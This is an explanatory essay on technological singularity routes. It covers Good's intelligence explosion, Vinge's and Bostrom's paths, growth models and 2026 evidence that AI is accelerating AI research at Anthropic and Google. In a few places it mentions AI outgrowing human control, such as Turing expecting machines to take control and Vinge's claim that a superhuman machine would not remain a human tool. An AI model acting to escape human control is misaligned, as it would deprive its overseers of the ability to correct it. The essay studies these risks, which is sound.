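# Would a technological singularity come from AI or by another route, and what difference does it make to planning for risk?

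## What a singularity is, and the routes proposed to it

A technological singularity is a supposed point at which technical progress reinforces itself so strongly that it changes the world faster than people can follow or steer. In the best-known version, people build an artificial intelligence (AI) that is better than they are at designing machines, that AI designs a better one, and each round goes faster than the last. The writers who gave the idea its present form also named other technologies that might start the same kind of loop, including the genetic enhancement of people, direct links between brains and computers, and large networks of people and computers. A route to a singularity is a technology whose feedback loop would drive the change.

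The proposed routes are easy to list but harder to compare, partly because people use "singularity" for different events, and partly because a feedback loop can exist for centuries without running away. Both difficulties go back to the idea's early history.

### From a remark to a mechanism

The earliest known use of "singularity" to describe technological change is in a sentence from Ulam's (1958) obituary of his friend, *John von Neumann*. Ulam recalled a conversation between them about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes it brings to human life. That progress seemed to approach "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as people know them could not continue. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally, often because it goes to infinity. In that sentence, Ulam gave no date or cause and did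 not mention thinking machines. Because he was paraphrasing a conversation, it is unclear which of the two men chose the word.

Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments, traces part of the mechanism to Alan Turing, who said in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should expect them to take control. The statistician I. J. Good (1959) added a feedback loop in an IBM lecture, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, reasoning that people could set a good enough machine to designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow.

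The version usually quoted came six years later, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which defined such a machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, those could design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. This loop, in which smarter minds make still smarter minds, faster each time, is the intelligence explosion. Good thought human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He called the first one the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to explain how to keep it under control, a condition that later quotations often drop.

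Good wrote about machines, but almost nothing in his argument depends on that. The argument is just as strong or weak with "people with enhanced minds" in place of "ultraintelligent machine" and "enhancing minds" in place of "designing machines". This is why the subject includes routes other than AI.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, predicted in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He added that he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He thought von Neumann had only ordinary progress in mind, whereas Vinge considered superhuman minds the essence of the singularity. Without them, he wrote, there would be "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".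 He thought Good had described the runaway improvement in machine intelligence but not its most disturbing consequence, which was that such a machine would no more be a tool of humans than humans are tools of rabbits.

### Four routes in 1993, five in 2014

Vinge listed four ways in which greater-than-human intelligence might arrive:

- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
- large computer networks which, together with their users, "wake up" as a superhuman entity;
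- interfaces between people and computers so intimate that the users themselves count as superhuman;
- biological improvement of the human intellect.

He took confidence from the number of routes, because more routes make it likelier that one will succeed. But by his own account the first three all depend in large part on better computer hardware, so a stall in hardware would have slowed all three together. He also based his 2005–2030 window on the hardware trend, so it has little to do with the biological route, for which he offered no separate forecast. He did describe what failure would look like: engineers would be unable to automate chip design as it grew more complex, performance curves would flatten early in the 2000s, and the world would have some very powerful hardware that never produced superhuman intelligence.

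Vinge grouped networks and interfaces under the name intelligence amplification, which now covers any way of making people more intelligent, whether by biology or by close coupling with machines. It is surprising now that he judged this route "a much easier road to the achievement of superhumanity than pure AI", though he was not convinced that it would be safer. He thought it would be easier because the hardest development problems are already solved in humans, so building on an existing mind should be easier than working out what a mind is and then constructing a machine that is all of that. He thought a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get full marks on any written intelligence test. He saw the internet as the fastest-moving of the projects he discussed and thought it might bring about the Singularity first.

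This was a sensible bet in 1993, but it relied on Vinge's mistaken assumption that people had to understand intelligence before they could build it. Good had similarly held that the designer of an ultraintelligent machine would need to know more about the human brain, human thought, or both. The leading AI systems of 2026 were built with machine learning, in which a program adjusts itself to fit data, and their makers never had to work out what human thought is.

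Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, gave a longer list than Vinge's in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. His five paths to superintelligence are artificial intelligence, whole brain emulation, biological cognition, brain–computer interfaces, and networks and organisations. According to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a set of notes on the book, he defines a superintelligence as a mind that far outperforms people in nearly every field that matters. Whole brain emulation, the only path missing from Vinge's list, means scanning a particular brain and running a computer model of it detailed enough to think and act as that brain would. According to *A Visualization of Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence*, Bostrom thought that only two of the five paths lead all the way to superintelligence.

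| Route | On Vinge's list (1993) | On Bostrom's list (2014) | Bostrom's view of where it leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | Yes | Yes | Full superintelligence |
| Whole brain emulation | No | Yes | Full superintelligence |
| Biological enhancement | Yes | Yes | A weak form, and faster work on AI and emulation |
| Brain–computer interfaces | Yes | Yes | Unlikely to yield superintelligence |
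| Networks and organisations | Yes | Yes | Faster work on AI and emulation |

The last column matters more than the number of routes, because several routes lead into another one. In a 2014 article for The Conversation, Bostrom called the enhancement of human biology perhaps the most attractive path to machine superintelligence, though an indirect one. He expected smarter people to do better computer science, which would make machines overtake them sooner rather than help them keep up. He also thought that attempts to copy a whole brain would probably lead to neuromorphic AI, which borrows mechanisms from the brain without copying any one brain, well before they succeeded. The question of which route comes first may then have two answers, since the technology that starts the acceleration may not be the one that finishes it.

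The computer scientist Marcus Hutter argued in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) that physical and biological limits probably rule out any singularity based on drugs or genetic engineering. He allowed that joining a brain to a computer might lead to one. But he expected only the artificial part to grow, until the biological brain became superfluous, which would make such interfaces a slow route to AI.

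Neither list includes self-expanding industry, in which factories build more factories with less and less human labour. Later writers added it, but whether it belongs depends on how "singularity" is defined.

### One word, several events

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers distinguishes three existing uses of the term. In the loose sense, ever faster technological change has unpredictable consequences. In the very strict sense, speed and intelligence go to infinity. In the moderate or "core" sense, which Chalmers himself uses, a singularity is Good's intelligence explosion, whether or not anything becomes infinite. Hutter prefers the strict sense, an infinite change of an observable quantity in finite time, but concedes that the laws of physics will probably prevent it.

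The differences between these senses matter when people argue about whether a singularity has begun. In July 2026, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that the world was now in the singularity and described the transition as one exponential curve with no single tipping point. He was using the term in the loose sense, so the objection that nothing has gone to infinity doesn't address his claim.

In *The Singularity Controversy*, Amnon Eden (2016), who directed a study of the debate for a London think tank, identifies three ingredients that careful accounts of the singularity share: acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. Acceleration is a rising rate of growth in some quantity, though authors disagree widely about which quantity. Eden uses "discontinuity" to mean a turning point beyond which people cannot foresee events, much as nobody outside a black hole can see past its horizon.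 It is possible to accept some of these ingredients and reject others. Eden's examples include the physicist Eric Chaisson, who accepts acceleration and superintelligence but denies the discontinuity, because he sees no reason to think this step is more important on a cosmic scale than earlier ones.

Eden also finds that "singularity" refers to two separate events, even when all three ingredients are in place. One is software minds surpassing humanity, which writers usually present as a grave threat. The other is people becoming superintelligent by merging their biology with technology, usually presented as liberation from disease, ageing and hunger. Newspapers confuse the two, and so do magazines that try to correct the newspapers. A forecast of "the singularity by 2045" could therefore mean either that humanity loses control of the world or that humanity is greatly improved.

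The distinction is useful, but the fact that writers attach dread to machines and hope to enhanced people does not establish which event would be more dangerous. Brain emulation is also hard to classify, since an emulation is software with a human mind in it. Self-expanding industry falls outside both events because it need not contain a superhuman mind, so Vinge would not have called it a singularity. It does fit von Neumann's remark, which mentions only accelerating technology and the end of human affairs as people know them. This wider sense is better for comparing routes because it leaves open what kind of mind is involved, if any.

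### When a loop runs away

Every proposed route involves feedback, in which better research tools or better researchers produce still better ones. Feedback is common but rarely leads to runaway growth. A short equation can distinguish the cases that do from those that don't.

Let A stand for research ability, the capacity to improve whatever does the research. It need not be intelligence in general. As Chalmers pointed out, an explosion requires only some capacity whose growth increases the ability to create systems with more of it; programming skill might do. Other abilities that people care about, such as doing science or making weapons, then explode only so far as they go along with that one. Suppose A grows according to

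dA/dt = cA^(1+b)

The left side is the speed at which ability improves. The constant c sets the overall pace, and b measures how the feedback changes as ability rises.

If b = 0, the speed of improvement is proportional to ability, so ability grows exponentially, doubling at regular intervals. This growth can be very fast, but it does not run away, because the percentage growth rate stays constant.

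If b is above 0, the percentage rate itself rises with A. Solving the equation from a starting ability A0 gives

A(t) = A0 / (1 − b·c·A0^b·t)^(1/b)

and the bottom of that fraction reaches zero at

t* = 1/(b·c·A0^b)

Ability becomes infinite at t*, which is a singularity in the original sense of the word. Mathematicians call the curve hyperbolic. Each doubling takes 2^(−b) times as long as the one before, so when b is above 0, infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. If b is below 0, each doubling takes longer than the last. Ability still grows without limit, but its percentage growth rate keeps falling.

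Suppose the first doubling takes two years. The value of b then decides everything else:

| b | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold) | Time to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.41 times | about 150 years | never |
| 0 | the same | 20 years | never |
| 0.1 | 0.93 times | about 15 years | about 30 years |
| 0.5 | 0.71 times | about 6.6 years | about 6.8 years |
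| 1 | half | just under 4 years | 4 years |

Only one of the rows for 0 and 0.1 has a singularity, yet for the first ten doublings they are only five years apart. Noise in real measurements of progress would make them hard to tell apart in time. Early data on a route can show that ability is growing quickly, but it is much weaker evidence about the sign of b.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) reports a model of Bostrom's in which intelligence first doubles after 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level at 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at month 18. A curve with b at roughly 0.78 reproduces all three figures. Thorstad thinks that growth assumptions like this need far stronger support than anyone has given them, and two of his reasons apply directly to b. One is that good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy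 ones. The number of drugs approved per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, fell from more than forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. This effect lowers b whether people or machines do the research. The other reason is that rapid growth over one period is weak evidence about later growth, as with a 1960 model of world population that reached infinity in 2026. So b need not be constant, and may be positive for a few doublings and negative after that.

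Chalmers saw the same weak point in his own argument. It depends on what he calls a proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He gave an example of how this could fail, in which a 10% gain in one generation yields 5% in the next, then 2.5%, and so on. Intelligence would then level off about 21% above where it started, however many generations followed. Each generation would still be smarter than the last and build a smarter successor, so Good's premises would seem to hold without an intelligence explosion.

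Energy, matter and the speed of light are all finite, so a positive b means that growth accelerates until it meets some outside limit, not that anything becomes infinite. How much the limit matters depends on where it lies. Hutter notes that present computers are so far from what physics allows that reaching the limit would transform the world almost as thoroughly as a true singularity. A limit just above the human level would allow much less change.

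### The length of a cycle

The equation treats improvement as continuous, but real improvement comes in rounds. The cycle time is how long a round takes before its results can speed up the next one.

The classic example is a thought experiment about computer speed that the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff set out in 1985 and Eliezer Yudkowsky, another writer on AI, shortened in 1996. Chalmers and Hutter both quote the short version. Computing speed doubles every two years of research. Now let the researchers be programs running on those computers. After two years their speed doubles, so the next two years' worth of work takes them one year by the clock, and the round after that takes six months. The rounds add up as

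2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4

and infinitely many of them fit into four years. This is the case b = 1 in the table, reached by another road. Chalmers calls it a speed explosion and keeps it apart from an intelligence explosion, since a mind can get faster without getting any cleverer, although the two would reinforce each other.

The arithmetic is sound, but it depends on everything in a round speeding up along with the researchers. The whole cycle of design, manufacture and installation has to fit into about a day and a half by the tenth round, and about two minutes by the twentieth. Before then, building a chip factory, running an experiment or making a delivery will take a minimum amount of time that faster thinking can't reduce. Thorstad makes this point about hardware, which needs mines, plants, capital equipment and a great deal of energy, and adds that a single step that can't be sped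 up is enough to hold back the rest.

Suppose that no cycle can be shorter than six months. The first lasts two years, the second one year, and every later one six months. After four years, when the unrestricted loop reaches infinity, ability has grown sixteenfold. It then doubles twice a year, so growth stays exponential. Ability still passes a thousandfold in year seven, and people might well fail to follow or steer such a change. But seven years would give them time to notice and respond, which they would not have if ability shot up to infinity at year four.

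Suppose the cycle is instead a human generation of 25 years. Even on the very generous assumption that each generation had twice the research ability of the last, there would be four doublings in a century, and a thousandfold gain would take 250 years. Faster thinking would barely shorten this cycle, because most of it is the time a child takes to grow up.

So a route can have strong feedback and still be slow. Machinery, biology or institutions limit how short its cycle time can be, and that limit has to be determined separately from b.

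### Whether the method extends

Those numbers matter only if a route can go past the human level. To judge this, Chalmers asks whether a method of making minds is "extendible", meaning that people can easily improve it and that improving it yields more intelligent minds.

Chalmers gives sexual reproduction as an example of a method that may not be extendible. It reliably produces human-level intelligence, but doing it better does not produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation has a similar problem. A crude early emulation can be improved, but the improvements only bring it closer to the original brain, so a perfect emulation of an average person is only as intelligent as that person. Going further requires something else, such as running the emulation on faster hardware, running many together, altering them, or using what they reveal about the brain to build a different kind of mind.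 Chalmers thinks all of this is plausible, and counts it as emulation speeding up some other path. Writing programs by hand, machine learning and artificial evolution seem extendible to him from the start, since people nearly always find ways to improve a program, a learning algorithm or a selection procedure.

Enhanced brains fall in between. A person with an improved mind might discover further improvements that nobody else could have found, starting a series of them. But Chalmers expects that as long as a biological core remains, the speed of biological processing, and perhaps the brain's architecture, will limit how far this can go. He suspects that brain enhancement is at best the first stage of an intelligence explosion, and that something non-biological would have to finish it.

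A method of creating minds is extendible if improving the method produces better minds. This doesn't guarantee that those minds will improve the method enough, or soon enough, to keep the loop accelerating. Chalmers allows that genetic engineering might one day make reproduction extendible. Even then, the children would need a couple of decades before they could start work on the next generation.

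## Artificial intelligence that speeds up its own research

The leading AI companies now have their models write most of their code, including code for building the next models. This is close to the feedback loop that Good described, and it is the only proposed route where such a loop is already having a measurable effect. At one company, outside researchers with access to internal data estimate that models are improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI is helping. There is much less evidence on whether the loop could keep accelerating without more chips and more money.

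### One round of the loop

AI research is mostly trial and error. A researcher thinks of a way to train models better, writes code to test it, runs an experiment on a cluster of chips and looks at the results. Most ideas fail. The ones that work go into the training method for the next large model, which takes weeks or months to train. The research speeds itself up as models take over these jobs. A better model writes and debugs more of the code, runs more of the experiments unattended and suggests more of the ideas, so the next improvement to the training method comes sooner.

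Programming was the first part of AI research to be largely automated. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's AI, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave a similar figure for OpenAI in April, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*, an explainer on recursive self-improvement (AI speeding up its own research).

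Better training methods matter because they work like extra hardware. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), compares the three drivers of AI progress over the past decade. Computing power ("compute") per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year, and spending on compute about 2.5-fold. Algorithmic efficiency, which measures how little compute a given level of performance requires, has improved about threefold a year, and some recent estimates are nearer sixfold. Multiplying 1.5, 2.5 and 3 gives a little over 11, which the report rounds down to tenfold yearly growth in "effective compute". Algorithmic efficiency is the largest of the three factors even on the lower estimate, and it is the easiest for AI to speed up because the work happens entirely on computers.

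### Software, chip design and chip production

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, a 2025 paper from the research group Forethought, divides the AI route into three loops. In the software loop, AI finds better algorithms and training methods for existing chips. In the chip-technology loop, AI designs better chips. In the chip-production loop, it helps make more of them, which eventually means building new factories.

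The loops run at very different speeds. A software improvement requires a training run, and the finished model can start work the same day. A new chip design usually takes a year or more to reach data centres, and a new chip factory takes several years. Forethought expects AI to automate the fastest loop, software, first and chip production last.

If better software alone can keep progress accelerating, the result is what Forethought calls a software intelligence explosion. It would need no new hardware and could be over before any new chip factory opened. If software gains slow too soon, better chips might keep progress accelerating, and if those aren't enough either, the feedback loop would also have to include chip production. Arguments against a software-only explosion are therefore often arguments for a slower AI singularity, and only sometimes arguments against any AI singularity. The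 chip-technology feedback loop has also started, though only slightly so far. Genewein and colleagues mention that AI has found improvements to circuits in production chips.

### How quickly ideas get harder to find

Researchers summarise the strength of the software loop in a number called r, which is how many times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Suppose a field has put in 1,000 researcher-years so far. If the next 1,000 double its software's efficiency, r is 1, and if they quadruple it, r is 2.

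To see why 1 is the dividing line, suppose that AI does all the research and that doubling software efficiency lets the same chips do twice as much of it. Each doubling of efficiency needs 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the one before, because the easy ideas have gone. But the researchers now work twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes

2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last. When r is 1 the two effects cancel and growth is exponential. When r is above 1 the doublings get shorter, and when it is below 1 they get longer. In the growth equation for research ability, this makes b equal to 1 − 1/r.

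Estimates of r are few and vary widely. The usual method is to take a field with a long record and divide the growth rate of its software efficiency by that of its research effort. Computer vision, in which programs recognise images, has some of the best data, which suggest an r of about 1.4. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, adjusted the historical figures. They raised r because efficiency measures leave out new abilities, and lowered it because past researchers had a growing supply of chips. Their central estimate was about 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. The table shows what these values would mean if the first doubling took six months.

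| r | Effort for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.7 times | 2.8 times | about 9,000 years |
| 1 | twice | the same | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 1.8 times | 0.89 times | about 3 years |
| 1.4 | 1.6 times | 0.82 times | about 2.4 years |
| 3.6 | 1.2 times | 0.61 times | about 15 months |

The 9,000-year figure shows that with r at 0.4, the software loop would contribute almost nothing by itself. It is not a forecast, because people would keep buying chips in the meantime. The central estimate of r is only slightly above 1, the point beyond which progress accelerates, and the adjustments behind it are partly guesswork. On these numbers, a software explosion seems somewhat more likely than not, but it would be unreasonable to be confident either way. The value of r would also presumably fall as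 software approached the best any program could do on a given chip.

### What could slow the loop down

The calculation assumed that faster researchers mean faster research, but researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

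If AI doubles the labour and the number of chips stays the same, progress becomes only about 1.46 times as fast (2^0.55). A thousandfold increase in labour makes it about 45 times as fast. In this model, r has to exceed 1/0.55, or about 1.8, before the loop accelerates on a fixed stock of chips, and the 1.4 from computer vision is below that threshold. The central estimate of 1.2 already allows for limited compute, so comparing it with 1.8 would count that limit twice. In some economists' models the constraint is stricter, because a fixed amount of equipment puts a ceiling on what any amount of labour can achieve.

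The main reply is that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. If each chip can run twice as many experiments, both inputs have doubled and the threshold drops back to 1. This works for ideas that researchers can test on small models, but not for ideas whose value shows only at full scale, because the full scale keeps growing. Better researchers also waste less compute, since they choose more promising experiments, catch mistakes before a run starts and stop failing runs early. That could plausibly make each chip several times more useful, but a long explosion would need something like a thousandfold gain, which is harder to believe.

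Training runs are a different kind of delay, because a large one can take months however clever its designers are. But companies have some choice over how long a run lasts. If a company's methods become four times as efficient, it can train a model as good as its last one in a quarter of the time, train a better model, or split the gain between the two. Long runs would slow an intelligence explosion, but they don't set a fixed minimum for the cycle the way childhood does for genetic enhancement. Companies can also improve a model after its main training run, with further training that teaches it to solve problems and write code.

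Some work may also resist automation. If AI did 90% of a research project instantly, the project would go only ten times as fast, because the other 10% would take as long as before. In a July 2026 note for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, Thomas Kwa examined how tight this limit is. He started from a report that Anthropic was producing eight times as much code. If coding used to take half of researchers' time, and coding and other work can partly substitute for each other, total output rises to about 2.8 times its earlier level (the square root of eight). If the other work were a strict bottleneck, code output could at most have doubled, since researchers who no longer had to code would have only twice as much time for everything else. An eightfold rise is therefore evidence against a strict bottleneck, if the extra code is useful.

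Kwa's proviso that a line of code was as valuable as before is a large one, and colleagues at METR disagreed with his assumptions and conclusion. One reply to the note was that AI lets a team test more ideas in code without finding good ones any more often. In that case, code output would rise much faster than progress.

### Measuring the speed-up in 2026

In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues consider AI's effect on AI research the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains in capability. They think outsiders would measure this effect far less reliably than AI companies would. METR's experience supports this second view. In August 2025 it began an experiment on how much AI tools speed up programmers, but by February 2026 it no longer trusted the results. More and more developers were declining to take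 part because they did not want to work without AI, and their absence probably made the speed-up look smaller than it was.

Surveys may instead overstate the gains. Respondents to a survey that METR published in May said that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and about three times as fast. METR gave tentative reasons for doubting that the gains were so large. A November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that the abilities that matter for AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

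The best evidence comes from one company, Anthropic, where a METR team spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 examining internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR takes donations but no payment for such work. The team concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

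The main published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many tests. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR says this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

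METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration is less well supported than the estimate of the acceleration itself. METR had no decisive evidence of AI's role, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. AI systems had not yet carried out major, high-impact model-training tasks on their own. METR also thought other factors had probably contributed to the faster progress of late 2025.

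Readers can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This finding matters most to the question of a runaway loop, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

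METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. Tadepalli objects that Anthropic probably also increased its compute for experiments, because giving researchers more chips is more worthwhile when AI makes them more productive. In the labour-and-compute model, AI would have to multiply labour by about 7.4 to triple the speed of software progress if compute for experiments stayed fixed. If that compute also rises, tripling both is enough. On Tadepalli's accounting, AI contributed less than half of the acceleration.

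If the extra speed comes from AI labour alone, the software loop is strong. But if half of it comes from extra chips, sustaining it requires ever larger purchases, and the loop depends on how fast chip factories can expand. Published figures could help to settle which is the case. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes reporting how the company allocates compute and how much of its research AI performs.

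### Anthropic's threshold

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the threshold for dramatic acceleration in Anthropic's safety policy. The company crosses this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research, and automation is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on its assessment, thought Anthropic had already crossed it.

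In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less sure in a private version of the same document. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

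According to Cotra, Anthropic said in a securities filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The threshold covers expected as well as observed progress, so the statement is partly a forecast and isn't a second measurement that confirms METR's.

### Why Google's account differed

A month earlier, by contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) had found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of the company's AI research and development. AI was automating some components of the work, but people remained involved.

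On 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the AI was helping to design model architectures, tune settings, generate training data and debug. Kavukcuoglu did not claim that this self-improvement ran without people.

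The report and the remark may both be true. Google released three more models between them, so the facts may have changed. AI can also contribute a great deal to progress without making it faster. If ideas are becoming harder to find, a lab may need more and more help from AI just to keep its old pace. Frequent releases are weak evidence of faster progress, since a lab can release models more often without improving them faster. For the period it covers, the October finding should carry more weight than Kavukcuoglu's remark, because it comes from a formal risk assessment rather than an interview.

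The difference between Google and Anthropic may be real, since their models and ways of working differ. But the method of measurement also affects the result. METR's figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed a single index, and at the low end Anthropic would show hardly any acceleration either.

Another measure of AI progress is pretraining loss, which reflects how well a model can compress text before the later training that teaches it to solve problems and act as an assistant. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on 4 December by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, shows that this loss has fallen over time at the company. OpenAI had published a curve a month earlier that also shows a fall. The curves show that the underlying models keep getting better, but not whether people or AI found the improvements, or how much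 came from better methods and how much from more compute.

Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool, for example for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss doesn't reflect the training that comes after pretraining, whereas AECI measures the finished model. If AI were mainly speeding up that later training, AECI would rise faster, while the loss curve could keep much the same shape as before.

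### What a doubling implies

Overall progress includes growth in training compute, which AI researchers don't speed up by writing better code. Doubling the overall rate through software alone therefore requires software progress to more than double. Cotra puts the necessary factor at 2.5 to 3. Genewein and colleagues' figures give a similar range of 2.8 to 3.3, if compute in the largest training runs grows fourfold a year and software efficiency three- to sixfold. Cotra allows for a somewhat smaller effect of AI and uses 2 to 3, then squares it on the assumption that labour and experiments matter equally. Effective labour would then have to increase four- to ninefold. Ideas also get harder to find as research speeds up, which brings the estimate to roughly tenfold today.

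In other words, Anthropic's researchers would be working as if they had ten days for each day that passes outside. METR gave little weight to informal polls of Anthropic staff, in which answers ran as high as twelvefold, because the staff had not thought about their answers for long. Tadepalli's argument also affects Cotra's estimate, because a much smaller increase in labour would have been enough if compute for experiments grew faster than usual.

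Cotra then considers what happens if the speed-up compounds, so that better models speed up research more and lead to better models sooner. On a naive extrapolation, superintelligence would arrive within a year. Recent forecasts have been too cautious. According to Mowshowitz, for example, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

But the measured doubling is weak evidence about r. So far, AI has sped up research largely by taking over tasks from people, which would make research faster even if r were 0.5. Such gains can be very large, but they end when there are no more tasks to take over. After that, the loop depends fully on whether better software outpaces the growing difficulty of improving it further. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, makes a related distinction when it tests statistically whether AI capabilities have accelerated. Its candidate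 curves include a straight line that steepens once and several curves that keep steepening. One year at double speed is consistent with either kind. If Anthropic's pace doubles again without an unusual increase in chips, a single step will be a much less plausible explanation.

### After human-level AI

The loop might carry AI to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI that can do nearly all the mental work that people can. *From AGI to ASI*, by Hutter, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg and others, discusses what might follow. It informally describes artificial superintelligence (ASI) as a system more capable than large organisations of people, which is a higher bar than outperforming any one person.

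Artificial general intelligence (AGI) could lead to artificial superintelligence (ASI) by four paths. Developers could scale up the same kind of system with more compute. They could discover a new kind of AI that learns or reasons better. Large numbers of AGIs could work together to do what no single one can. Or AI could improve itself recursively. These paths can run at the same time, so superintelligence could still arrive even if AI did little to speed up its own research. If effective compute kept growing tenfold a year, after ten years it would be enough to run ten billion copies of a system for every copy running now.

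More copies would not necessarily be much smarter. Genewein and colleagues say that each further step in ability might need exponentially more compute, in which case tenfold yearly growth in compute would produce only linear progress. Even so, existing abilities would become very cheap. If the compute cost of a given job fell only fourfold a year, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. They call this "cognitive industrialization", and it could transform society even if no mind were smarter than those that already exist.

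They accept that recursive improvement could in principle produce hyperbolic growth, but they regard sustained growth of that kind as a strong assumption. Natural systems usually meet some friction first, and their growth follows an S-shaped curve. Nobody knows at what point friction would slow automated AI research, which has only just begun. They think that if the friction turns out to be weak, the arrival of AGI may matter less as a single event than as one step in a series of upheavals, as AI brings breakthroughs in one field of science and technology after another. They don't assume that superintelligence would make every imagined technology possible, including the uploading of a human brain.

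## Emulating human brains on computers

Whole brain emulation, often called uploading, has a feedback loop almost as direct as AI's, because people could copy a working emulation like any other file. However, it is much further from working than AI. Researchers have mapped the complete wiring of a worm's brain and a fruit fly's, but not a mouse's, and the best whole-brain models of the worm and the fly can't learn.

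*State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation only has to produce the same outputs as the original, while an emulation has to produce them through the same internal dynamics, at some chosen level of detail. The difference matters if the emulated mind is to do new work, because a model that only imitates known behaviour may fail in unfamiliar situations.

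### Scanning a preserved brain

Emulation has three stages: scanning a preserved brain, turning the scan into a working model, and running the model. Many of the available figures come from *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* (2026), a memo on the forum LessWrong. Pulse Augur, a news aggregator, lists its author as djbinder. That is probably Damon Binder, who has a physics doctorate and is a senior researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, according to MATS's *Damon Binder*. The author used the AI model Claude for many of the calculations, which are rough.

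The scan has to show which neurons connect to which, and how strongly. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals to another. At roughly 100 bits per synapse, a description of the wiring would take up about 2 petabytes. The raw images would take up half a million times as much space, because the microscope has to resolve details about 15 nanometres across throughout the brain.

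No known method can scan a living brain in enough detail to emulate it. The best brain scanners cannot distinguish details smaller than about a tenth of a millimetre, and microscopes for living tissue can image only to a depth of about a millimetre. Technicians would therefore have to preserve a dead brain chemically, cut it up and image the pieces.

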